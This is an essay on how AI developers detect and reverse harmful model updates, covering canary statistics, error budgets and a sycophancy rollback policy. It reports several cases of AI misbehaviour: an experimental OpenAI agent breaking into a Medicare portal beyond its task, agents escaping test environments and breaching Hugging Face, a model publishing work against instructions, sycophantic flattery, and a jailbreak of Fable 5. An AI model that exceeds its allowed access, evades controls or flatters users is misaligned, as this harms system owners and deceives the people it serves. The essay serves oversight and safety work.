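Even common and unwelcome faults can take weeks to identify. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three infrastructure faults had degraded Claude's answers, starting with a routing fault on 5 August. Users began complaining that month, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It began investigating only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

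Some invented complaint rates show why the early reports were so easy to miss. Suppose that users complain about 1% of normal answers and 5% of degraded ones. With 0.8% of requests affected, as in the first weeks of the routing fault, the overall complaint rate is

0.992 × 1% + 0.008 × 5% ≈ 1.03%,

barely above normal. At the fault's peak, when it affected 16% of requests, the rate would be 1.64%. Anthropic did see a jump in negative reports on 29 August, but did not immediately connect it with the routine change to traffic that it had made that day.

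The low average also understated the effect on some people, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

Two more faults followed from changes on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Although this fault was easy to see, Anthropic did not roll back the change until 2 September. The other affected how some models chose their next word. Anthropic rolled it back for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, but for Opus 3 only on 12 September, after noticing user reports that fitted the same fault.

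Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the degradation that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules then slowed the investigation by limiting when engineers could read conversations, especially ones that users had not submitted as feedback. As a result, engineers could not examine many of the answers they needed to reproduce the faults. These rules protect users, and Anthropic did not propose dropping them. If a customer's contract barred the developer from storing conversations at all, engineers could not review them later even with good reason.

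Monitoring is harder still when other companies host the model, as Amazon and Google do for many Claude customers. The routing fault peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The other two faults affected neither service, so reports from different platforms were confusing. People who use another company's product built on Claude also lack the feedback button in Anthropic's apps and the feedback command in Claude Code.

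Anthropic began deploying the routing fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault appeared, and finished on Amazon's service by 18 September, 44 days after it appeared.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI took even longer to find a more serious incident in its own records. One of its agents broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, early on 19 June 2026 Canberra time (18 June in California). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

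The agent used an experimental model that OpenAI was training and evaluating internally, without all the safeguards of its public products. The agent's task was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions, using published statistics. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, then found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal's server and retrieve internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records.

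OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The team found it during a review of billions of earlier training and evaluation runs, which the company had begun because of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI waited another 29 days, until 10 September, to tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and agency staff first saw the message the following afternoon. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

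For most of the summer, OpenAI had the records that showed the break-in, but nobody had recognised it. Even after OpenAI found the relevant run, it was unclear what the agent had done. In its email, OpenAI said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys, but its public statement of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved (reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, 2026). In the statement, OpenAI also apologised and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

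The model was still in development, so OpenAI had no release to roll back. But a released agent could break into a server in the same way, and a developer that took 54 days to notice would roll back too late to prevent it.

### Better monitors after each incident

Supporters of detect-and-revert can reply that developers have since improved the monitors responsible for these delays. After the faults of 2025, Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. OpenAI's monitoring has improved more. In June 2026, a break-in went unnoticed for weeks. When a model in training got round its internet restrictions that September, OpenAI's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted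 environments*.

OpenAI also replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face attack with its new monitors running. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped from their test environment, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems in the real incident. This is weaker evidence than the September case, because OpenAI already knew how the attack had unfolded when it improved the monitors. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation of the result. It also reports that the original attack began in evaluations where OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for this kind of misbehaviour, so some of the improvement comes from monitoring more of the company's work.

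Coverage is still incomplete. In November OpenAI wrote that it monitors frontier models in "most" internal and external deployment settings. METR, an outside organisation that signed an agreement with OpenAI that month, will assess monitoring as part of its work on the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That could provide some of the missing independent evidence about training, but not about how well OpenAI monitors public use of its models.

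Even a fast alert may come too late. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, it aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If a serious violation seemed likely, staff had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the activity if they could not. The two steps allow an hour in total, which is about how long OpenAI's long-running model took to find a vulnerability in the incident where it published work outside the company against its instructions.

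OpenAI's improvements mainly concern agents that break rules inside its own systems, where it keeps detailed records and knows what the agent was supposed to do. It is much harder to write a rule that separates a chatbot comforting a lonely person from one making that person dependent on it, and the person may be happy with either. OpenAI could replay the Hugging Face attack because it knew which records to use, but a developer cannot test a new monitor this way against a harm nobody has yet recognised.

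## How much safety a clean trial period can show

Suppose a developer gives an update to a small share of its users for a week, and its monitors find nothing seriously wrong. How dangerous the update could still be depends on the number of conversations, how many failures the monitors would have caught, and what the developer already knew about the model.

### The rule of three

If a model does serious harm in one conversation in 100, each conversation has a 0.99 chance of being harmless, and the chance that 300 in a row are harmless is 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. So after 300 clean conversations, either the model does serious harm in fewer than one conversation in 100, or the developer has seen a result that had at most about a 5% chance of happening.

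The same reasoning works for any rate. If the model does harm in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of n clean ones is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

According to the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n independent trials without a failure is about 3/n. To show with 95% confidence that a model does serious harm in fewer than one conversation in a million, a developer therefore needs about three million clean conversations.

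The 95% means that a model with a failure rate above the bound would have failed at least once in 95% or more of such trials. It is not the probability that the model is safe enough. A developer that often produces dangerous updates will still see some of them pass.

### When the monitor misses most failures

A conversation counts as clean if the monitor finds nothing wrong with it, but monitors miss things. If a monitor catches a fraction d of the harmful conversations, the developer sees failures at a rate of p × d, and the bound becomes

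p ≈ 3/(n × d).

If a monitor catches only a tenth of failures, showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes 30 million clean conversations instead of three million.

Now take a canary release of ten million conversations, with a true harm rate of one in a million and the same monitor. The model harms about ten people, and the developer can expect to detect one of them. The chance that it detects none is

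(1 − 0.1/1,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ 0.37.

So more than a third of the time, the developer sees a clean canary. If it knows how weak its monitor is, it will correctly conclude that the failure rate could be as high as three in a million. If it believes the monitor catches 90% of failures, it will calculate an upper bound of one in three million, which is a third of the true rate. If the monitor never catches a certain kind of harm, no number of clean conversations gives any bound on that harm's rate.

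Large developers can collect clean conversations quickly. If 5% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users each had one conversation a week, OpenAI would have 30 million conversations in half a week. A start-up with 10,000 conversations a day would need about eight years to collect as many. Even OpenAI would struggle with the rarest harms, because showing a rate below one in a billion with the weaker monitor takes 30 billion conversations, or 25 weeks with every user having one conversation a week. OpenAI replaced the first version of GPT-6 Luna after three weeks, well before it could have collected that many.

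### Limits that aviation reached first

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago, when regulators wanted catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

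Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails about once in ten billion hours. Engineers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

ChatGPT's users could accumulate ten billion hours of use in a week if each of them spent a little over eight hours on it. But those hours would come from the public using a released product, and Butler and Finelli asked what engineers can establish before anybody depends on the software. A developer can get past their limit only by exposing people to the chatbot.

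Fixing faults during a trial brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from tests of a military-style command and control system, in which engineers tried to repair the cause of each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so the remaining faults rarely cause failures, and removing each one improves the system only slightly.

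A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a system. In their view, developers can gain confidence that a repair has not made the system worse only by running the repaired software for a long time without a failure. An AI developer that trains its model further in response to each problem therefore has to accumulate much of its failure-free running time again.

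### Adding what was known before the trial

Unlike the rule of three, Bayesian inference uses what the developer knew before the trial. It starts with a prior (how likely each possible failure rate is) and updates it with the trial's results. However, nobody can honestly state a complete prior for a new system. An engineer might be able to defend "I am 90% sure that it meets our target", but not a precise probability for every possible failure rate.

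Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement of prior belief and makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without one to show that it is at least as safe. With conservative Bayesian inference, the car needs 69 million miles if engineers are 90% sure beforehand that it is a hundred times safer than American drivers, and 476 million if they are only 10% sure.

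The calculation is simple if we use odds. Being 90% sure means odds of 9 to 1, and 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The worst case is that the other 10% of the probability belongs to cars only just more dangerous than the limit, because those are the hardest to expose. The clean miles must therefore make such a car 19/9 ≈ 2.1 times less plausible. That happens when it would have had only a 47% chance of driving so far without a fatal accident, which gives n × p ≈ 0.75 instead of the rule's 3. For engineers who start at 1 to 9, the factor is 171 and n × p is about 5.1. (A small correction for the accidents that even the safer car would have gives the published figures.)

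The same method shows how much the prior matters in the canary of ten million conversations. Suppose the monitor catches a tenth of failures and detects none during the canary. A developer that was 90% sure its model was far safer than one harm in a million can now be about 96% sure that the model meets that limit, while a developer that was 10% sure can now be only about 23% sure.

### Confidence bootstrapping

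Any assessment made before release may also be wrong. Strigini (2025) illustrates how much this matters with invented figures for new airliners. Suppose that 90% of newly certified models have an accident at most once in ten million flights, but that 10% prove much worse and have one in every hundred. A passenger who knows nothing else about a new model accepts a risk of up to

0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001,

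or one in 1,000, almost all of which comes from the possibility that the certifiers were wrong.

A short period of operation can remove much of that risk. A model that crashes once in 100 flights has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500, so after 500 safe flights the risk on the next one falls to about 7 in a million. A strength of staged rollout is that a small trial quickly exposes the worst mistakes. But there is about a 10% chance of a crash during the 500 flights. Developers can accept such a trial much more easily if the failure is a bad answer than if it is a plane crash.

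Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, turn this idea into a method. The operator starts on a small scale, and each clean period justifies expanding to a larger scale. Aviation arguably does this already. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that test flights cannot show that an aircraft type will be safe for its whole life, but that regulators need confidence only in the first six months, when few of the aircraft are flying. Those months then provide evidence for the next six months.

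The method asks how likely the system is to get through the next phase without a single mishap. Its main input is the probability, judged before operation, that the system has no dangerous fault at all. Bishop and colleagues calculate how high this must be:

| Size of the next phase, compared with all clean operation so far | Prior confidence needed for 95% confidence in the next phase | Prior confidence needed for 99% |
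|---|---|---|
| 0.04 times | 7% | 53% |
| 0.2 times | 50% | 86% |
| Equal | 82% | 96% |
| 5 times | 92% | 98% |
| 10 times | 93% | 99% |
| 100 times | 95% | 99% |

The row for five times shows how the calculation works. The developer starts with an 8% chance that a fault exists. The most troublesome fault is one rare enough to stay hidden in the trial but common enough to appear in the next phase. Here it has about a 70% chance of staying hidden in the trial. After a clean trial, the chance that such a fault exists is

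(0.08 × 0.7) / (0.92 + 0.08 × 0.7) ≈ 0.057.

The chance that the fault stays hidden through a phase five times as long is 0.7^5 ≈ 0.17, so the risk of a mishap is 0.057 × 0.83 ≈ 4.8%. A rarer fault would probably stay hidden longer, and a more common one would probably have appeared in the trial.

This is the best formal defence of staged rollout, because it proves that a cautious operator can expand safely without first showing that the system will be safe for its whole life. It also shows how much depends on the size of the steps. A developer that tries an update on 5% of traffic for a day and then gives it to everyone for a week makes the next phase 140 times as large as the trial. It must have almost all of the required 95% confidence before the trial starts. A developer that is only 50% sure can still proceed, but each phase may add a fifth to the total use so far, so it would need nearly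 30 clean phases to reach the same total. Each phase also carries its own 5% risk, so the developer could easily encounter the fault over that many phases.

The method also cannot justify the first step. Before any operation, the developer with 92% confidence has only that 92% to rely on. Bishop and colleagues attribute confidence in the earliest phase to careful development, verification and testing, the work a developer hopes to avoid when it uses rollout instead of assurance.

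Nobody could be 92% sure that a large language model has no dangerous faults, and Bishop and colleagues don't expect this of ordinary self-driving cars either. For complex systems, they suggest that engineers aim for confidence that the failure rate is too low to matter over the period in question. In their example, a decision maker is 80% sure that a car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres. Treating such a car as fault-free is a good enough approximation for the first million kilometres of test driving, in which it would have at most a 1% chance of an accident.

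The equivalent for ten million chatbot conversations is a rate of one serious harm in a billion. To make the next phase five times as large, a developer would need to be 92% sure of that rate before the trial, and tests on a few million prompts cannot justify that confidence. The approximation also soon stops being valid as use grows. At a billion conversations a week, even a model that safe would cause about one serious harm a week. Bishop and colleagues say that their method stops being adequate once even an acceptable system would be bound to have mishaps, because a single mishap removes all the confidence built up so far. The method therefore suits grave harms early in a release better than the ordinary faults that every chatbot has.

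### Carrying evidence over to a new version

All these calculations assume the system stays the same. A developer that updates its model every few weeks would like to count the old version's clean record in favour of the new one, and Zhao and colleagues calculate when it can. Suppose the old version of a self-driving car has driven the 69 million miles it needed. If engineers are certain the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million. If they are 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, far more than the old version did.

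The new version needs more evidence than the old one did, even though the old one's record is favourable. The engineers were 90% sure from their own assessment that the old version met its safety target, but they have made no such assessment of the new one. They know only that it is probably no worse than the old version. If they assessed it and again became 90% sure, 69 million miles would be enough. In this example, renewed assurance is stronger evidence of the new version's safety than the old version's entire clean record.

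Small doubts about each update also add up. If a developer is 99% sure that each update is no worse than the last, and the doubts are independent, then after 20 updates it can be only 0.99^20 ≈ 82% sure that none of them made the model worse. For chatbots, 99% may be too high. The second version of GPT-6 Luna, for example, made more factual errors than the first. A developer might more easily defend the claim that an update is no worse if the update is a one-line edit to a system prompt, or if the claim covers only one narrow kind of harm.

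Recent work suggests that evidence of safety in one setting has some value in another, but not much. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has operated safely in winter and will now operate in summer. Difficult conditions make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the paper assumes 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. Under this assumption, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. With 200 clean summer scenarios, adding the 1,000 from winter raises confidence that the car meets its safety limit from 84.4% to about 89.9%, and further winter driving adds almost nothing.

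Even at an exchange rate of roughly eight to one, old conversations are useful to a developer that has hundreds of millions of them, until the benefit levels off. But Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume the car itself does not change, and they leave software updates to future work. A round of post-training changes the AI system itself, and users may then use it differently too.

### Records that do not say what went wrong

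The value of old evidence also depends on how much detail the developer kept. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a self-driving car's safety monitor, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre. A chatbot's safety classifier can fail in the same two ways, by blocking a harmless request or letting a harmful one through.

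Whether the records distinguish missed dangers from needless interventions makes no difference until something fails, but then it can matter enormously. Suppose the record shows a missed danger, and the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor's rare errors would practically all be needless interventions. In the worst case, that single miss is overwhelming evidence that the monitor is not good, and no amount of clean operation restores the assessor's confidence. If the record lists only "one failure", the same assessor will calculate that confidence can recover.

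An assessor who can defend a minimum rate for each kind of error does better, but may still need far more evidence. In one example, after about 900 billion clean decisions and one failure, the monitor needs about ten trillion more, roughly 1,000 times as many as the less detailed record suggests. These figures don't carry over to chatbots, because they are worst-case results and no AI developer will run a trial on that scale. But the error runs in the same direction, so a developer that records only the total number of flagged conversations may think it has been cautious when it has been too optimistic.

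### Independence, users and attackers

The rule of three assumes that every conversation has the same chance of failure and that no conversation affects another. Software often breaks these assumptions. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, mention cars that make several mistakes in a row after driving conditions suddenly change, and programs whose internal state stays corrupted after one failure. A long clean run can therefore be misleading, because the system may have spent the whole trial in easy conditions.

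If assessors allow for this possibility, more clean evidence can eventually make them less confident. In Salako and Muhammad's calculations, confidence rises with the number of clean decisions and then falls towards zero, because a very long clean run starts to look more like luck than reliability. Salako and Zhao conclude that testing is futile unless assessors have enough confidence before they start.

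One reason chatbot conversations are not statistically independent is that the same people return. Ten million conversations might come from two million people. If a harm depends entirely on the person, such as a tendency to develop delusions, then someone's fifth conversation may add nothing to the first four. The effective sample is then two million people, and the bound is 1.5 per million people rather than 0.3 per million conversations. A week-long canary also includes nobody who has confided in the new version for six months, so the sample size is zero for harms that take that long to develop.

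Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict winter accidents. With a chatbot, the users themselves change the conditions by learning what a new model can do, giving it harder tasks and connecting it to more tools. A clean first month can make the second more dangerous, because users may check the model's work less often as they come to trust it.

The assumption fails most completely for attackers, because they search for failures instead of running into them by chance. Suppose it takes an average of 10,000 hours to find a way past a model's safeguards. Testers who spend 1,000 hours, roughly as long as outside testers spent on Claude Fable 5, have about a 90% chance of finding nothing. If 1,000 people then try for ten hours each after the release, there is about a 63% chance that at least one succeeds.

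In road accident statistics, that success would count as one failure in 10,000 hours. But the attacker can reuse the method on the next request, or post it online for others to copy. The safeguards might then fail on most of the harmful requests that use it, even though the developer has not changed the model since a clean trial the week before.

A developer can still use the rule of three for accidental failures in short conversations if it has measured how many of them its monitor misses. For misuse, it can learn more from how long skilled attackers take to find a working method and how quickly it can then block that method.

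## Error budgets and rollback thresholds set in advance

Even when a trial produces evidence that an update is harmful, someone has to decide how much harm justifies reversing it. If the people deciding also want the release to succeed, they can usually find a reason to wait for more data. Software engineers try to avoid this by agreeing on a numerical threshold for rollback before the release.

### Google's error budget

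Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out the rule for an imaginary online game whose servers receive new code every day. The service level objective is 99.9%, so the game may fail 0.1% of requests. If it receives a million requests in four weeks, its error budget is

1,000,000 × (1 − 0.999) = 1,000 errors.

While the game stays within this budget, the team may release as normal. If the game has exceeded the budget over the preceding four weeks, the team stops all changes except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults until the game meets its objective again. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget (200 errors), the team must write a post-mortem (an analysis of what went wrong) that includes at least one top-priority action to address the root cause.

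A million requests in four weeks is about 1,500 an hour. Google's faulty version, which fails 20% of requests, would use up the budget in under three and a half hours if it served all the traffic. If it ran as a canary with 5% of the traffic, it would take nearly three days to do so.

Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* argues that the error budget removes a conflict between engineers responsible for reliability and those who want to ship new features, because both know beforehand what will stop releases. The example policy also lists acceptable excuses in advance. For instance, the team may keep working on new features if a company-wide network problem caused the errors. If people disagree about the calculation, the chief technology officer decides.

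A rule like this only works if the company follows it. Google Cloud (2018) concedes that one very bad day could use up a month's budget and freeze releases for a month, which "may not be acceptable". It suggests that the team then at least release much less often. An AI company in close competition would find a month's freeze even harder to accept, so it would do better with a milder rule that it enforces than with a strict one that everyone expects it to waive.

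An exhausted error budget stops the next release but does not reverse the current one. Stopping changes helps Google because changes cause roughly 70% of its outages. But if a chatbot already flatters people too much, it will keep doing so while releases are stopped. The developer therefore also needs a rollback threshold, a measured level of bad behaviour at which it must reverse the current release.

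### A policy for sycophantic answers

A server usually records an error when a web request fails, but it records a sycophantic answer as a successful request. The developer therefore has to define sycophancy and grade answers for it. The policy below uses invented numbers to show what the developer would have to settle before a release.

| Part of the policy | Rule |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Share of answers that praise or agree with users against the evidence or their interests, among conversations where people ask about their own plans, beliefs or work |
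| Grader | A language model with written instructions, which does not know which version wrote the answer. People also grade a random sample from each version |
| Sample | 2,000 conversations a day from each version for five days, one per user |
| Baseline | The old version over the same five days, assumed here to be sycophantic in 4% of these answers |
| Rollback threshold | Reverse the update if its rate exceeds the old version's by 1.5 percentage points after one day, 1.1 after two, 0.9 after three, and 0.7 after four or five |
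| Error budget | 5% over any four weeks. Above this, release only fixes |
| Observation window | Five days with 1% of users, then two more weeks of sampling after the full release |
| Override | Any engineer on duty may reverse the update. To keep it past a threshold, the head of safety and a senior manager outside the product team must both agree |
| Record of overrides | The exact versions, measured rates, number of users exposed, reasons, names and an expiry date |

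The indicator leaves out requests for recipes and spreadsheet formulas because including them would make a rise in sycophancy harder to detect. If users ask for advice in one conversation in 50, and sycophancy rises from 4% to 8% of those conversations, the overall rate rises only from 0.08% to 0.16%.

An average can also hide harm to a few people. Engineers at Netflix point out that an update can leave the average delay before a film starts unchanged while making the longest delays much worse, and the customers who already wait longest are the most likely to leave. Likewise, an updated model might flatter most users slightly less and a few vulnerable users much more. To see this, the developer would need to follow individual users in a separate sample.

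The budget guards against slow decline, which a comparison with the previous version misses. Three updates that each raised the rate by half a point would bring it to 5.5%, which is over budget. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) recommends comparing important abilities with a fixed reference version and testing any new reference against the one it replaces. If a developer replaces its reference four times, allowing a decline of half a point each time, and lets an update be one point worse than the latest reference, the total decline is at most three points.

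The policy makes it easier to reverse an update than to keep it, because the product team has more reason to keep it. After a year or so, the record of overrides would also show how often overriding a threshold had been the right decision.

### Looking at the data every day

Engineers want to check a trial every day, since waiting prolongs any harm, but each check gives chance another opportunity to look like a real difference. In a conventional test at the 5% level, there is a one-in-20 chance of finding a difference between two identical versions. That holds only if engineers test once. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated what happens when researchers test repeatedly as results come in:

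| Number of tests | Chance of a false alarm if each test uses the 5% level | Level each test needs to keep the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

A false alarm is certain if the number of tests is unlimited. Pocock was worried about cancer trials. Of the 38 trials with an answer to a survey question about stopping early, 22 had no rule for it. He also advised keeping interim results partly secret, because doctors who see an interesting but inconclusive difference may change their behavior for the rest of the trial.

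The sycophancy policy uses his correction for five tests. If both versions have a rate of 4%, the standard error of the difference between them, with n conversations each, is

√(2 × 0.04 × 0.96 / n),

which is 0.62 percentage points after one day and 0.28 after five. A level of 1.58% corresponds to 2.41 standard errors, which gives thresholds of 1.5 and 0.7 points. Half of the false alarms would show the update to be better, so the policy would reverse a harmless update about 2.5% of the time. If an update really raised the rate to 5%, the policy would catch it about nine times in ten.

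Stricter limits don't necessarily make a trial much longer. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* reports a simulation in which one extra look at the data, with limits chosen to keep the false-alarm rate on target, raised the largest sample needed from 500 to at most 519.

Pocock's method requires engineers to fix the number of tests in advance, but a sequential test lets them check whenever they like. Suppose they want to know whether a new version gives sycophantic answers 4% or 6% of the time. They start with a score of 1. A sycophantic answer is 6/4 = 1.5 times as likely if the rate is 6%, so each one multiplies the score by 1.5. Any other answer multiplies it by 0.94/0.96 ≈ 0.98. If the true rate is 4%, the expected score stays at 1, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with £1 and cannot borrow has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever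 reaching £20. Engineers can therefore check after every answer and raise the alarm when the score reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the true rate is 6%, the score takes about 660 answers on average to reach 20.

In practice, engineers do not know the old version's exact rate or how bad the new one might be, so their tests compare two groups and allow for many possible differences. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, describe such a test, which a commercial A/B testing company offered to thousands of clients. They think people are right to want to watch their experiments continuously, and that the statistics should allow it. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports a simulation that ran a test after every ten survey respondents. Conventional tests produced far too many false alarms, while the sequential test's false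 alarm rate stayed below 5%.

Netflix adopted sequential tests after its developers kept repeating tests designed to be used once. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that one canary revealed slower starts after about 65 seconds and another revealed failed playback after 11 seconds. Netflix's earlier method would have taken at least 30 minutes. A chatbot developer can't expect to detect sycophancy that quickly, because a person or program has to grade every answer. It could more quickly detect changes in incidents that monitors already count, such as blocked actions by agents. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes a sequential test for error counts in a canary.

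These methods limit false alarms, but clearing a harmful update is worse for safety. Engineers who check every hour whether an update looks acceptable, and expand it the first time it does, will eventually expand a bad one by chance. Lindon and colleagues address this with a rule that engineers end a trial without an alarm only when they can be confident that any difference is smaller than a tolerance they chose beforehand.

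### Would the policy have worked in April 2025?

A policy based on the measurements OpenAI used for release decisions in April 2025 would not have stopped the GPT-4o update. None of those measurements tracked sycophancy, and users in the A/B test liked the new version. If OpenAI had set a budget for thumbs-down ratings, the faulty version might well have used less of it than the old one.

If OpenAI had used the sycophancy policy, the update would probably have crossed the threshold. People complained as soon as the rollout began, so the increase was probably well above 0.7 points. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so a 1% trial would have reached five million people. If one in 50 asked for advice, the trial would have produced 100,000 suitable conversations in a week, far more than the 10,000 the policy needs. The five-day window would also have prevented OpenAI from expanding the update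 to everyone in about a day.

The March version would have been harder to catch, because the budget could have caught it only if OpenAI had based the limit on how much flattery is acceptable. A developer that chooses 5% because its current model is at 4% has made that model's behaviour the standard.

A developer cannot set a threshold for a harm that nobody has identified, but it could require an explanation for any large change in a metric, even an improvement. The faulty version made people more likely to come back every day, so this rule would have required someone to explain why. Developers want updates to change how people use a product, so the rule would often flag harmless changes and should lead to a review instead of an automatic rollback.

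A written objection from a tester could have the same effect. OpenAI has promised to block launches on such evidence when necessary, but has not said how much evidence it would require.

### When the grader is too generous

The policy depends on the grader being accurate. Lonkar simulates 3,000 campaigns, in each of which an AI agent proposes ten updates to itself. Each update has an even chance of being harmful, and a harmful one lowers the agent's true score by 0.10. The rule accepts an update only if it appears, with high confidence, to raise the score by at least 0.05. But the grader overstates the gain from each update by 0.25, so a harmful update appears to raise the score by 0.15. The rule accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns.

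That number follows almost entirely from the set-up. The chance that ten updates include at least one harmful one is

1 − 0.5^10 ≈ 0.999,

or about 2,997 campaigns in 3,000. So the rule accepted a harmful update in essentially every campaign that had one. When the grader overrated updates by only 0.10, harmful ones appeared to make no difference and the rule accepted none. The simulation therefore does not show how often real developers accept harmful updates, and Lonkar does not claim that it does. It does show that more data cannot correct a biased grader, since the result was the same with 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 observations for each measurement.

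The same could happen with sycophancy. Suppose that an update raises the true rate from 5% to 8%, but also makes the flattery subtler. If the grader recognises 80% of the old version's sycophantic answers and 50% of the new version's, it reports

0.05 × 0.80 = 4% for the old version

and

0.08 × 0.50 = 4% for the new one.

The developer would see no change. This is more likely if the developer also used the grader in training, because the model may then have learned to flatter in ways the grader does not recognise.

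Lonkar's remedy is to compare the grader with a more trustworthy procedure, such as careful human grading, on a fresh sample for every update, and to subtract the estimated bias. With this correction, the rule accepted no harmful updates. With 5,000 observations it also rejected between a quarter and a half of the good ones, but with 20,000 it accepted them all. But when the sample used for the correction was unrepresentative and produced a bias estimate of 0.05 instead of 0.25, the rule accepted harmful updates in all 3,000 campaigns. A developer could make this mistake by checking its grader on tidy test questions and then using it on distressed users.

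The full correction is also expensive. In one of Lonkar's examples, a developer needs 67,651 of these comparisons to judge the first update on a single measure, and more for each later update. Few developers would pay people to do that every few weeks, but a much smaller check can reveal a large bias. In the example above, people grading 2,000 answers from each version would find about 100 sycophantic answers from the old version and 160 from the new one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

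### Harms that cannot have a budget

A developer can set an error budget for a behaviour if each failure is tolerable and the harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of failures. Needless refusals, wordy answers and mild flattery meet both conditions. But if each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users had one conversation a week, a 99.9% objective would permit 1.2 million failures a week, which would be unacceptable if each failure encouraged someone to stop taking their medication.

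Even one event is too many when an agent attacks another company or a model helps someone build a biological weapon. Lonkar recommends separate hard limits for rare catastrophes because an average score would dilute them. One confirmed case should then be enough for the developer to act, although rollback may not be the right correction.

A limit of zero disasters is exceeded only once the first one has happened. To act earlier, the developer can set a budget for near misses. Suppose agents try to leave their test environment ten times a week and the controls stop 99% of attempts. An escape should then happen about every ten weeks. If an update doubles the number of attempts, an escape should happen about every five weeks, but the developer can see the increase in blocked attempts before any agent escapes.

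### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Developers and governments also have to agree on which jailbreaks count as serious. Anthropic published *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) after a reported jailbreak led to the model's suspension. It states that the industry has no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity and that governments have no agreed standard for when to act. Anthropic was drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies, and proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria.

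Capability gain is high if the jailbreak lets users do much more than they could with existing tools, including weaker models. Breadth is high if the same technique works for many kinds of attack. Ease of weaponization is high if one or two prompts are enough, and low if the attacker needs skill and many attempts. Discoverability is high if the technique is already available online, and low if finding it takes specialist knowledge.

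The jailbreak that prompted the proposal shows why the scale could help. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. The capability gain would therefore be low, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion about its own model. If the companies and the government had agreed on the scale beforehand, they could have argued about one score instead of about what should count.

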